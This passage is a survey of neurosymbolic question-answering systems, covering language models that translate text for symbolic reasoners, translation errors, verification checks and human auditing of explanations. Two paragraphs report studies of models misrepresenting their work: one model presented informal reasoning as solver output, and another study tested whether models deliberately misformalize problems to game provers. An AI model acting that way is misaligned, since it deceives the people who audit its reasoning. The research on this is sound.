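The experiment measured how well the systems read causal statements. None of them answered a question, and nobody tested whether people could find errors in the output. Lian and Forbus base their case for the hybrid's transparency on its design, which lets an inspector see which lexicon entry produced a quantity. But Phi-4 alone also produced an explicit list, with the cause and the effect labeled, and a reasoner could pass signs along links built from that list. The difference is that "speed" in CNLU's output is a concept in NextKB with other facts attached to it, while Phi-4's terms often have no counterpart there.

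### Errors on each side

A program could catch some of Phi-4's errors simply by counting quantities and signs. For a statement about rock layers, Phi-4 gave depth as the effect but left out the sign. For one about a gentle slope, it merged three effects into a single quantity called "speed-erosion-availability-water" and gave that quantity three signs.

Another of Phi-4's errors is debatable. For the statement "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster", it gave convection as the cause. Lian and Forbus say the cause should be the age of the Earth, so the answer got no credit. They take it as a sign that Phi-4 picks out words that often occur together instead of the underlying quantity. But the statement presents faster convection as the reason for faster plate tectonics, and many readers would probably agree with Phi-4's answer.

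CNLU often failed to parse long sentences. It also had trouble with "more", "less" and "higher", because the procedure for extending the lexicon covers only adjectives such as "denser". This is a serious gap for QuaRTz, where statements like the one about Mona's air begin with "More pollutants".

Phi-4's rewording sometimes made a statement worse. CNLU can read "More people need more resources" as it stands, but Phi-4 changed it to "People that are more in number need more resources than people". A longer statement links friction to a higher temperature through faster molecules and more energy. Phi-4's version kept only the rubbing surfaces and the energy, so no parser could have recovered the temperature from it.

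### Picking a meaning from a list

Zhao and Forbus gave Phi-4 even less freedom. CNLU finds 18 possible meanings for "turned" in "The traffic light turned yellow". Templates put each meaning into rough English, such as "turn is a becoming; traffic light is acted on during turned". Phi-4 chooses one by replying with its number, so it can't introduce a meaning that CNLU didn't propose.

The test covered 114 ambiguous words in 50 sentences. Phi-4 chose the right general category for 96 words (84.2%) and the exact meaning for 94 (82.5%). One of the researchers wrote the answer key alone, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias.

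This gives an inspector a short and complete record of the language model's contribution, consisting of the options and the number it chose, but no reason for the choice. CNLU also chooses meanings for ambiguous words one at a time, and each choice rules out incompatible meanings for later words, so an early mistake can force another. With about 2.3 ambiguous words per sentence and 82.5% accuracy per word, CNLU would get every word right in only about 65% of sentences if errors were independent.

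### The snowboarding question

In a 2025 pilot on QuaRel questions, Forbus gave the language model a larger role. In one question, Mike is snowboarding on snow and hits a piece of ice. He goes much faster on the ice because one surface is smoother, and the reader has to say whether that surface is (A) snow or (B) ice.

Phi-4 first splits the story into two situations that the reasoner can compare. With one prompt, it produced "Mike snowboarding on snow" and "Mike snowboarding on ice", which is what Forbus wanted. A slightly different prompt changed the second situation to "Mike hitting a piece of ice", which could describe a collision with a wall of ice. Forbus could not explain why the two prompts had different effects. He also notes that a model's response to the same prompt can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

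CNLU then reads the two short descriptions and looks for causal knowledge that applies to them. This knowledge comes from people. Forbus, in *Building Domain Theories for Commonsense Reasoning from Language-Grounded Ontologies*, describes attaching hand-written models to a few general concepts, such as motion, and letting more specific concepts inherit them. Snowboarding is a kind of motion in which one solid surface slides on another, so it inherits these links (the effect comes first):

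```
q-(speed, friction)
q-(distance, friction)
q+(temperature, friction)
q-(friction, smoothness)
```

Nobody has to write a separate model for snowboarding, sledding or skating. But a link may be wrong for one kind of motion, and nobody will have checked that case. The knowledge base also lacked the fact that people use snowboards for snowboarding, and its entry for "on" did not yet identify the snow as the surface.

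Phi-4's last task is to name two quantities. The "query" is the quantity that the question asks about, and the "input" is another quantity that differs between the situations. It wrote:

```
Query: smoothness 1
Input: friction -1
```

The input line means that friction is lower on the ice. Differential qualitative analysis then needs only one step. Friction falls as smoothness rises, so lower friction implies that the ice is smoother, and the answer is (B).

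### An inference inside the translation

The question doesn't mention friction. It gives a difference in speed, and in QuaRel's notation a faithful translation would be:

```
qrel(speed, higher, world2) →
    qrel(smoothness, higher, world1) ; qrel(smoothness, higher, world2)
```

Here world2 is the ice. Starting from this line, the reasoner would need q-(speed, friction) to infer lower friction from higher speed, and then q-(friction, smoothness) to infer greater smoothness from lower friction. Phi-4 supplied the result of the first step as though it were a fact from the story. In the prompt, Forbus had told it in capital letters not to solve the problem, but had also asked for any quantity that varies between the situations, which friction does.

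Half of the reasoning therefore happens inside the network and is missing from the explicit record that an auditor would check. The record can't show how Phi-4 arrived at "friction −1". Phi-4 may have worked backwards from Mike's speed, as the symbolic reasoner would have done, or it may have relied on the fact that ice is slippery, without using the speed.

Changing the story would show whether Phi-4 uses the stated speed or relies on what it learned about ice in training. Suppose Mike goes much slower on the ice because one of the surfaces is smoother. The answer should now be (A), snow. If Phi-4 uses the speed, it will report higher friction on the ice, and the reasoner will choose (A). If it relies on its training, it will again write "friction −1", and the reasoner will derive (B) from a false premise. Forbus reports no such test. Until someone runs it, an inspector can't predict the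 answer to the changed question, even with every symbolic step visible.

A simple partial remedy would be to require the translator to quote the words that support each input. "Much faster on the ice" supports a difference in speed, but Phi-4 would have nothing to quote for friction. QuaRel's annotations offer another check because they record the comparison that the story makes. A grader could compare the annotation with Phi-4's input and see that the input has friction where the story has speed.

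### Two meanings of "1"

The numbers in Phi-4's two lines also follow opposite conventions. In the input line, 1 means the quantity is higher in the second situation. In the query line, 1 means answer (A) implies a higher value in the first situation.

| Line | What the number means |
|---|---|
| Input: friction −1 | Friction is lower on the ice than on the snow |
| Reasoner's result: smoothness +1 | Smoothness is higher on the ice than on the snow |
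| Query: smoothness 1 | (A) is right if smoothness is higher on the snow than on the ice |

Matching the +1 in the result with the 1 in the query would select (A), snow, which is wrong. Forbus's explanation that higher smoothness means choosing (A) holds only if "higher" refers to the snow. The program has to reverse one of the signs before comparing them.

The same thing happens in his other example. John and Rita go for a run, and Rita gets tired and takes a break on a park bench. Who has run further after twenty minutes, (A) John or (B) Rita? Phi-4 wrote "distance run 1" for the query and "rest duration 1" for the input, which means Rita rests longer. More rest means less distance, so the result is −1, a shorter distance for Rita. Comparing this directly with the 1 in the query would rule out John.

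Forbus had not yet joined the steps into a complete program, so he did not observe this error, but someone who builds one could make it. Explicit records make the error easy to find with two worked examples, and reversing one sign corrects it for every question. Phi-4 itself might also confuse the conventions on some questions and not on others, which would be harder to notice. QuaRel's logical forms avoid the problem by naming the world in every comparison, and a translator could do the same by writing "lower on ice" instead of "−1".

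### Right answers from loose translations

The story about John and Rita also shows that a correct answer reveals little about the translation. Phi-4 described Rita as running for some time and then resting for the remainder of the twenty minutes, but the story doesn't say how long she rested. Olmo2, another openly available model, reduced the story to "John runs" and "Rita rests", which leaves out that Rita ran too.

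Forbus notes that both versions still lead to the conclusion that John ran further. A multiple-choice test would often miss such mistakes, and he suggests that evaluating the internal model a system builds would give more confidence, though it takes more work. He proposes using the same analogy software that aligns the two situations to compare a system's model with a correct one and show where they differ.

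He plans to handle mistranslations by having the system go back and try another interpretation or query the language model again, but something has to trigger this. None of the links listed above involves rest, so a reasoner with only those links would get stuck on the input "rest duration" and could then request a different quantity. With "friction −1", it would produce an answer at once, and nothing would trigger a retry.

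*QSTRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about space and time, seems to make the opposite point. It warns that a single mistranslation will cause a symbolic reasoner to fail, and that the risk grows with the length of the problem. If a model translates each fact correctly 98% of the time, for example, it will get all of a 20-fact problem right only about 67% of the time. Both points can hold, because an error in a long problem with one exact solution is likely to produce a wrong answer, whereas QuaRel offers only two choices, so a mistranslated question can still be answered correctly by chance. A QuaRel score therefore overstates how well a model translates in a way that a score on longer problems would not.

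Automatic checks can remove some bad translations. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool for exploring arguments. A language model turns the user's plain English into a candidate fact or rule, and a conventional program rejects candidates that are malformed, refer to rules that don't exist or combine elements in structurally impossible ways. The program returns the errors to the model and stops after three failed attempts. Users can see which content came from the model.

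A check like this would have caught the missing sign in Phi-4's statement about rock layers. It would have accepted "friction −1", which has the right form and happens to be true. But if the record marked that line as coming from the language model, an inspector would know to compare it with the question.

### When the language model helps to write the causal model

In all the designs so far, people wrote the signed links. Forbus favors keeping it that way because he thinks language models make poor knowledge bases. He argues that they learn from text without any contact with the everyday world, and that their training rewards plausible text, which is at best correlated with correct reasoning.

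Hand-written models contain mistakes too. In Forbus's example model of precipitation, the formal lines correctly increase the amount of liquid and decrease the amount of vapor, but the English comment at the top describes a liquid vaporizing into the atmosphere, which is evaporation. The reasoner does not use the comment, so its answers are unaffected, but an inspector who read the comment instead of the formal lines would get the process backwards.

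*Preliminary Experiments of Qualitative Reasoning Model Construction Using Large Language Model* (Suzuki and Yoshioka, 2024) gave part of the modeling to GPT-4. In its single test problem, someone stretches a spring attached to a wall and releases it on a rough floor. GPT-4 identified the objects and described the motion, and the researchers used its description to select three processes: movement along a surface, spring movement and friction. A database they had prepared by hand supplied the causal relations for each process. GPT-4's wording varied, so the researchers had to rewrite it to match the database.

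GPT-4 then gave each quantity a starting sign, and a simulator worked out what could happen next. The simulated spring swings back and forth, and friction can bring it to rest. People built most of the causal model in this design, but GPT-4 filled gaps at two points.

The database did not specify which force opposes static friction, the force that holds an object in place before it slides. When Suzuki and Yoshioka asked GPT-4 which force acts as the reaction to static friction, it named the pull of the spring and cited Newton's third law. The simulation does need the spring's pull, because static friction holds the object against it, but GPT-4's reason is wrong. By Newton's third law, the reaction to the floor's force on the object is the object's force on the floor. If the researchers had stored only the relation, someone inspecting it later would see no sign that GPT-4 had justified it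 incorrectly.

GPT-4 also made an inference when it set the starting signs. It made the spring's pull negative, static friction positive, and the total force negative. The total's sign doesn't follow from the other two, because the sum of a negative and a positive force can be negative, zero or positive. Alan's two ramps have no definite answer for the same reason. GPT-4 presumably relied on the spring being "sufficiently" stretched, which is a sensible reading, but the simulator received the result as a given, just as Forbus's reasoner would have received the friction on the ice.

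### Signed diagrams from text

Later work has tested language models on writing all the links. Most of it comes from system dynamics, which models systems such as economies and ecosystems as networks of quantities. The field's causal loop diagrams consist of signed links like those in QuaRel but can include feedback loops. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on turning descriptions into such links. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on this task.

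GPT-4o, an older model, found every link but had trouble with positive links between falling quantities, such as that between slower particles and a lower temperature. Schoenberg and colleagues note that students of the method often find these links confusing too. An inspector would recognize the error on seeing it in a diagram, and could check all the other links between falling quantities for it.

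*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used a stricter test with newer models. A response passed only if its variables, link directions and link signs all matched the answer key and its diagram met any size limits. The commercial models passed between 75% (o4-mini) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the 53 tests. In their best configurations, three Gemini models passed all 24 tests that asked for a full diagram of a described system.

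These scores can't be compared directly with Phi-4's 89.86, because the texts and the scoring differ. They do weaken the case that rule-based parsing is the only way to get an explicit model, since a language model can now often write a correct one from a clear description. They don't address Forbus's objection to language models as knowledge bases, because the models in these tests copied relations described in the text. A QuaRel question usually omits the relation, so a model would have to supply the link between friction and speed for Mike's snowboard from memory.

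Two kinds of failure in Leitch's results are relevant to auditing. On tests that set a maximum size for the diagram, the commercial models added extra links 33% of the time, and models running on a local computer 49%. An invented link looks the same as one the text supports, so an inspector has to trace every link back to a sentence. The models also failed unusually often on a description in which one quantity affects another through a third that the text never names. Friction has this role in the snowboarding question. Phi-4 named it, but as an observation about the ice instead of a step in a causal chain.

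Leitch also tested a form of repair in which the model received an existing diagram and a passage describing additions, and had to return the new version with every old link intact. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this correctly in all eight tests, Claude Opus 4.5 in six, and o4-mini in only one. Asking a language model to correct one link can therefore damage others, much as retraining a network can. But with diagrams, a program can compare the old and new versions link by link and list every change, and a person can reject the ones that nobody asked for.

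## Logic-based hybrids in wider question answering

The trade-off between coverage and transparency also appears outside qualitative reasoning, and researchers have measured it most carefully on logic puzzles. The question about Alan's car needs one signed link, while a hard puzzle can contain 18 statements and take nine steps to solve. Most of these projects use a language model to translate the whole question into a formal program, rather than a rule-based parser like CNLU or the one written for QuaRel's friction questions. A solver, a conventional program that works out what follows from formal statements, then runs the translation to produce the answer.

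Two systems from 2023 set the pattern. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, used a different solver for each kind of puzzle. If a blue book stands to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five, the language model writes:

```
blue_book   ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
yellow_book ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
blue_book > yellow_book
```

The solver then looks for positions that satisfy every line. Pan and colleagues say this guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct, but the translation is sometimes wrong. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote that Dan > Eve, the same kind of mistake as swapping the wood and the carpet.

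*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate each question into first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some members of a group. The model produces ten translations, a theorem prover runs each one, and the most common result becomes the answer. This makes the record harder to read, because an inspector has up to ten translations to check, and they may give the same answer for different reasons.

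### Runnable programs and right answers

A single accuracy score does not distinguish programs that fail to run from programs that run but give the wrong answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that researchers therefore usually report the share of questions that yield a runnable program separately from the accuracy of those programs. The table gives both figures for Logic-LM with GPT-4, along with Logic-LM's overall accuracy on all questions and GPT-4's accuracy using chain of thought without a solver.

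| Questions | Runnable share | Accuracy when runnable | Overall accuracy | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (computer-generated) | 100.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter (computer-generated) | 99.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 100.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 35.1% |

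The runnable share is close to 100% for computer-generated questions and much lower for questions written by people. It is calculated over whole questions, while the CNLU hybrid's coverage score was calculated over quantities within a statement, so the two aren't comparable.

In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 and 38% for StarCoder+, a smaller open model. A typical error was to use "Summer" as a property in one line and as a thing that Alex loves in another. Because LINC makes ten attempts, only about 2% of GPT-4's final predictions on FOLIO were errors. Its overall accuracy was 72.5%, or about 74% on the questions where it produced a result. (Olausson and colleagues removed 22 faulty questions from FOLIO, so this isn't directly comparable with Logic-LM's score.)

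### When the program doesn't run

A system can abstain, repair the program, or fall back on the language model's own reasoning. The overall scores in the table include a fallback to chain of thought. If $r$ is the runnable share, $a$ the accuracy of runnable programs and $f$ the accuracy of the fallback, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = r\,a + (1 - r)\,f$$

For AR-LSAT, $0.430 = 0.326 \times 0.600 + 0.674 f$, so $f$ is about 35%, the same as chain of thought alone. The published percentages fit a total of 230 questions, which break down as follows.

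| | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program ran | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Fallback to chain of thought | 155 | 54 | 101 |
| Total | 230 | 99 | 131 |

If the system abstained whenever the program failed, it would answer only 75 questions and get 45 right. The fallback raises coverage from 33% to 100% and the number of right answers from 45 to 99, but 54 of those 99 (55%) have no formal record. On FOLIO, 30 of 161 right answers (19%) have none. Unless the system labels each answer with its source, a user could mistake a fallback answer for one the solver derived.

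Logic-LM repairs a program by sending the solver's error message back to the language model. This raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 79.9% to 85.8% on FOLIO and from 32.6% to 39.8% on AR-LSAT. The repaired FOLIO programs gave the right answer about three quarters of the time, hardly better than the fallback they replaced, so the repairs added formal records but almost no accuracy. An error message can show only that a program breaks the rules of the notation, and Pan and colleagues point out that a valid program can still misrepresent the problem.

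### The choice of formal language

Some failures depend on which formal language the model has to write. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven models translate the same puzzles into four formal languages, with no fallback. Average accuracy on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter was 45.8% with Pyke, whose rules resemble if-then statements, and 53.9% with answer set programming, another rule-based language. It was 60.4% with the logic notation of NLTK, a Python library, and 65.3% with standard first-order logic.

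The last two languages express the same logic and use the same prover, so only the notation differs. That five-point gap could partly be chance, but the differences for individual models were sometimes much larger. Llama-8B averaged 6.8% with answer set programming and 54.9% with NLTK. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did best with answer set programming, at 88.8%. So a low runnable share may reflect a model's unfamiliarity with a notation more than a poor understanding of the question.

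The formal language also limits what the record can contain, just as QuaRel's logical forms cannot represent both of Alan's ramps. Beiser and colleagues left FOLIO out of their tests with Pyke and answer set programming because those languages can't easily express the logic it needs. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that chooses a solver by sorting statements into types. It scored 57.9% on AR-LSAT, compared with 43.0% for Logic-LM (2023), but 71.4% on FOLIO, compared with Logic-LM's 78.9%. Its categories suit orderings and arithmetic, but many of FOLIO's freely worded statements fall into a generic category that gives little help in choosing a solver.

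A hybrid can also use an ordinary programming language. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Neurosymbolic Reasoning for Multilingual Tasks*, hid three numbers in long collections of news articles and asked for the largest. The model lists the numbers it finds as facts, then writes a line of Python that picks the maximum. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% this way and 90.2% with chain of thought, so the program made little difference to accuracy. But an inspector can see from the program which numbers the model compared and whether it missed one.

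### Programs that misstate the question

The most troublesome programs for an audit are those that run without errors but encode the wrong question. One LINC example has a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and a statement that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both but never wrote that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't derive that he gained knowledge and returned "Uncertain". An inspector who notices the gap can repair it by adding one line. In another example, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could no longer derive that the man was German.

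Translations that lose information tend to produce "Uncertain" instead of an incorrect conclusion. With GPT-4, LINC gave this answer to 57% of the FOLIO questions. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) used the same 182 questions and lists 65 (36%) as truly uncertain. When LINC answered "True" or "False", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. However, it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while chain of thought identified 75%.

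This is a better way to fail than QuaRel's, where a parser that drops a fact still leads to one of two definite answers. But it also inflates the scores, because a program that leaves out half the puzzle can get full credit when the correct answer is "Uncertain", much as QuaSP+ got credit for right answers from inexact logical forms.

Adding information is more dangerous than losing it. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models added assumptions with no basis in the source text, such as obligations that survive the end of an agreement. A solver applies these invented rules like any others. The study also found a model reasoning informally and presenting its output as if a solver had produced it. An inspector therefore needs the solver's own log, because a model can describe a formal derivation without having run a solver.

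*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) investigated whether models misstate questions on purpose to make them easier to prove. It examined 124 proofs that compiled but gave the wrong answer. A language model acting as judge classified 95 of them as faithful formalizations, which suggests that most of the errors had other causes. The true number of faithful formalizations may be lower, because the judge missed at least one clear mistake, in which a question about "a design by Max" had become one about a design that Max adores.

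### Checking the translation

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid using a language model as the judge. Their system runs each English sentence through a hand-built grammar, which produces all the readings it can find, and a solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The sentence "Every student read a book" has two readings:

$$\forall y\,(\text{Student}(y) \rightarrow \exists x\,(\text{Book}(x) \land \text{Read}(y,x)))$$

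$$\exists x\,(\text{Book}(x) \land \forall y\,(\text{Student}(y) \rightarrow \text{Read}(y,x)))$$

In the first, each student read a book, but not necessarily the same one, while in the second they all read the same book. FOL-Proof accepts either. It rejects a formula only after checking every reading it can express in logic, and it abstains if the search is incomplete or the check is inconclusive.

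Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error. It classified every pair correctly. The best language model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9% of the errors. Another common check translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, to see whether the result matches the original. This check caught 98.8% of the errors but accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. The judges were small models with around 4 to 7 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better.

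The researchers then let a reasoner answer puzzles using translations from three small models. Each table cell shows the share of all questions answered correctly, followed by the accuracy on questions the system answered.

| Translations used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First runnable one, unchecked | 76.5% / 85.2% | 85.3% / 88.4% | 51.1% / 98.6% |
| Certified ones only | 25.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |
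| Certified if possible, otherwise unchecked | 79.0% / 88.0% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 87.4% / 100% |

Requiring certificates eliminated wrong answers, but on ProofWriter it also eliminated two thirds of the right ones. A single uncertified statement leaves the whole puzzle unanswered, which is more likely to happen with longer puzzles.

The checker is also brittle, as earlier hand-built parsers were. FOL-Proof doesn't recognize synonyms in general, needs a separate set of conventions for each kind of text, and abstained on 22% of the ProofWriter translations that were known to be correct. It can also certify readings that people rarely intend, such as taking "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. The generated sentences in these benchmarks are much more uniform than the wording in QuaRel, which includes "barely a touch" and "stickier".

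Rejecting a translation can help a model repair it, but only to a limited extent. With up to three attempts at each of 500 rejected translations, a model fixed 4.8% with no feedback and 22.8% with a short diagnosis. It fixed 62.6% when it was given formulas for acceptable readings, but that is closer to copying the answer than to correcting a mistake.

Translations need checking even when the answer is right, because a wrong translation can leave the solver's verdict unchanged, as Olmo2's loose version of the story about John and Rita did. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on a learned verifier that looks for such errors.

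### Recent models with and without a solver

Canoğlu and Qara reran the 2023 systems with five recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They also tested a new hybrid that checks individual steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 95.2% |
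| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| Step-checking hybrid | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% |

On PrOntoQA, a solver no longer makes much difference. On FOLIO, recent models are better at translating but also better at reasoning without a solver. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 75.3% with chain of thought and 72.5% with LINC on the same 182 questions. The 2026 averages are 80.9% with chain of thought and 78.0% with LINC, so LINC is still about three points behind. On ProofWriter, LINC's lead over chain of thought has shrunk from 26 points with GPT-4 to about nine.

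Individual models differed widely from these averages. Answering ProofWriter questions directly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 53.3%, while GPT-5 Nano scored 96.4%, close to its 97.3% with LINC. Most of the five models are small and inexpensive, and Grok 4.3 ran at low reasoning effort, so the strongest current models probably need a solver less than these five do. Beiser and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.8% with chain of thought, compared with a best score of 100% with a solver.

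It is less clear how much the share of programs that run has improved. Logic-LM still produced runnable programs less consistently than LINC on FOLIO and ProofWriter. Canoğlu and Qara also left Logic-LM's fallback on, so an unknown share of its 83.1% on FOLIO came from answers without a formal record.

The step-checking hybrid comes closest to closing the coverage gap. The language model writes a proof as a list of steps and names the statements each step relies on. A prover checks each step separately, so a bad translation affects only the steps that use it. If the model concludes "True" or "False", the system keeps that answer. If it concludes "Uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original statements and the steps that passed.

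The model failed to produce a usable proof in only 2 of 4,085 runs, and 93% of the steps passed on the three harder datasets. But the prover changed the answer in only 378 runs, about 9%. In most of the others, the answer is the language model's own verdict, accompanied by checked steps. Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume that these steps explain how the model reached its verdict. The hybrid therefore gains coverage and accuracy by giving up what made Logic-LM attractive, that the answer comes from the record.

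The checked steps still help a user decide which answers to trust. On FOLIO, the model's original verdict was right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did. On ProverQA, it was right 65.3% of the time even when every step passed, mostly because the model took several sound steps and stopped before reaching the conclusion. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary chains of thought, translating each step into logic and identifying the premises that step relies on.

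The prover can introduce errors if the translated statements contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Such contradictions caused 41 of the 52 wrong changes that Canoğlu and Qara analyzed. A proof from contradictory premises is formally valid, so an inspector has to check the premises for consistency as well as the steps.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service built on this design. It tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. Amazon Web Services' launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

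An, Bayless and colleagues describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models translate the policy into formal rules once, and experts can then inspect, test and correct the rules before the service uses them. A correction to one rule therefore carries over to all later answers. In this respect, the service is closer to QuaRel, with its hand-written links, than to Logic-LM, which translates every statement again for each question.

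When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange, and a solver checks whether the translations agree. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two versions with a case where they differ. Its verdicts also distinguish an answer that must be true from one that is only possible.

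In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says this isn't enough. Admission with the normal senior discount costs $35.75 including tax, but the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a reduced price. Using $15 of credit lowers the discount but brings the total to about $35.34. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had wrongly accepted the answer and given plausible arguments for it.

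The company's own benchmark has 1,689 statements, and the results give a more mixed picture than the announcement.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of valid statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 55.0% | 7.3% |

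An and colleagues report that the service is 99.4% sound, where soundness is one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions (1 − 10/1,689). By this definition, a service that never approved anything would be 100% sound. A customer would probably care more about how often an approval is wrong, which is about one time in 18. The language model judge approved almost four times as many valid statements, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often. The service made only 179 approvals, so that difference could be due to chance. Counting both approvals and rejections, the service's accuracy on this benchmark was 42.4%, so the "99%" in the announcement can't describe performance on a test like this one.

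Unlike the judge, the service can give an inspector the rules behind a verdict or a counterexample like the one with the credits. No outside group appears to have published measurements of how well it works. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service supports only US English and reports its findings without blocking any content, so the customer has to decide what to do with a rejected answer.

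In June 2026, Amazon added tools to reduce ambiguous translations and to revise a policy's rules automatically until they pass the customer's tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). These tools could increase the share of answers that the service can approve. But rules can pass every test and still misstate the policy in a case that no test covers, so someone has to compare the revised rules with the original document.

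## Whether people catch more errors when they can see the steps

A derivation, a paragraph of reasoning or a list of policy rules can expose an error only if someone reads it and notices the error. Few researchers have tested whether people do so on qualitative questions. The one small experiment comes from Ren and colleagues, whose system turns the outputs of its neural modules into a sentence such as "large mass will cause more gravitational pull".

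Ten volunteers each received 30 QuaRTz questions. Half came with the original general statement and half with the system's sentence. The volunteers rated each text from 1 to 5.

| | Original statement | System's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per question | 31.1 seconds | 24.3 seconds |
| Explicitness | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Relevance | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Fluency | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Informativeness | 4.5 | 3.3 |

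The system's sentence uses only the question's terms, which probably explains both the time saved and the lower score for informativeness. But it also nearly states the answer, so the volunteers may have been faster because they copied it.

The experiment did not test whether the volunteers noticed wrong steps, although the materials probably contained some. By the earlier estimate, about 18% of the system's sentences for prediction questions have "more" where they should have "less", or the reverse. Together the volunteers saw 150 of the system's sentences, so perhaps 25 were wrong. Ren and colleagues don't report how the volunteers answered the questions with wrong sentences, or how many questions they got right overall.

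### Visible workings and missed mistakes

Larger experiments on other tasks give reasons for caution. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people over four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The formula added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of them.

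People who saw a two-feature formula for apartment prices were the best at guessing what it would predict, which in an audit would mean predicting the answer to a changed question. But seeing the formula didn't help people notice when it was wrong. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

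This finding rests mostly on that one apartment, which the researchers invented, but it recurred in a second experiment with 750 new people. The likely cause is information overload, with people too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the formula also did better in an experiment where they estimated every price before learning that a model existed.

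The battery-powered car on ice poses a similar risk. Its derivation is easy to follow, so a reader may not notice that the friction link doesn't apply. A reader who answers the question before reading the derivation may be more likely to catch the error.

### Easier to check than to solve

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general explanation for results like these. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it lets that person verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

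Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. People working with the program did better than either did alone in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed the check, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the program's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld made the classification themselves.

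On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a decision. Someone who wants to know whether the carpet has more resistance can check an argument about friction on its merits, wherever it came from. But Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases. They accept that a faithful explanation may help people debug a system or judge how it will behave on new cases, which are two of the main purposes of an audit.

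Their argument also suggests that seeing the steps would help little with the question about Alan's car. Checking the five-line derivation takes about as long as answering the question, and people rarely get such questions wrong anyway. Seeing the steps can help more when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In MechReasoner, for example, one counterexample refutes the claim that something must happen, even if finding it means searching thousands of possible changes. This advantage doesn't extend to proving the claim, since no single change can show that it holds for all of them. Similarly, a path drawn through a maze can prove that there is a way out, but one that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

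### Planted errors in written reasoning

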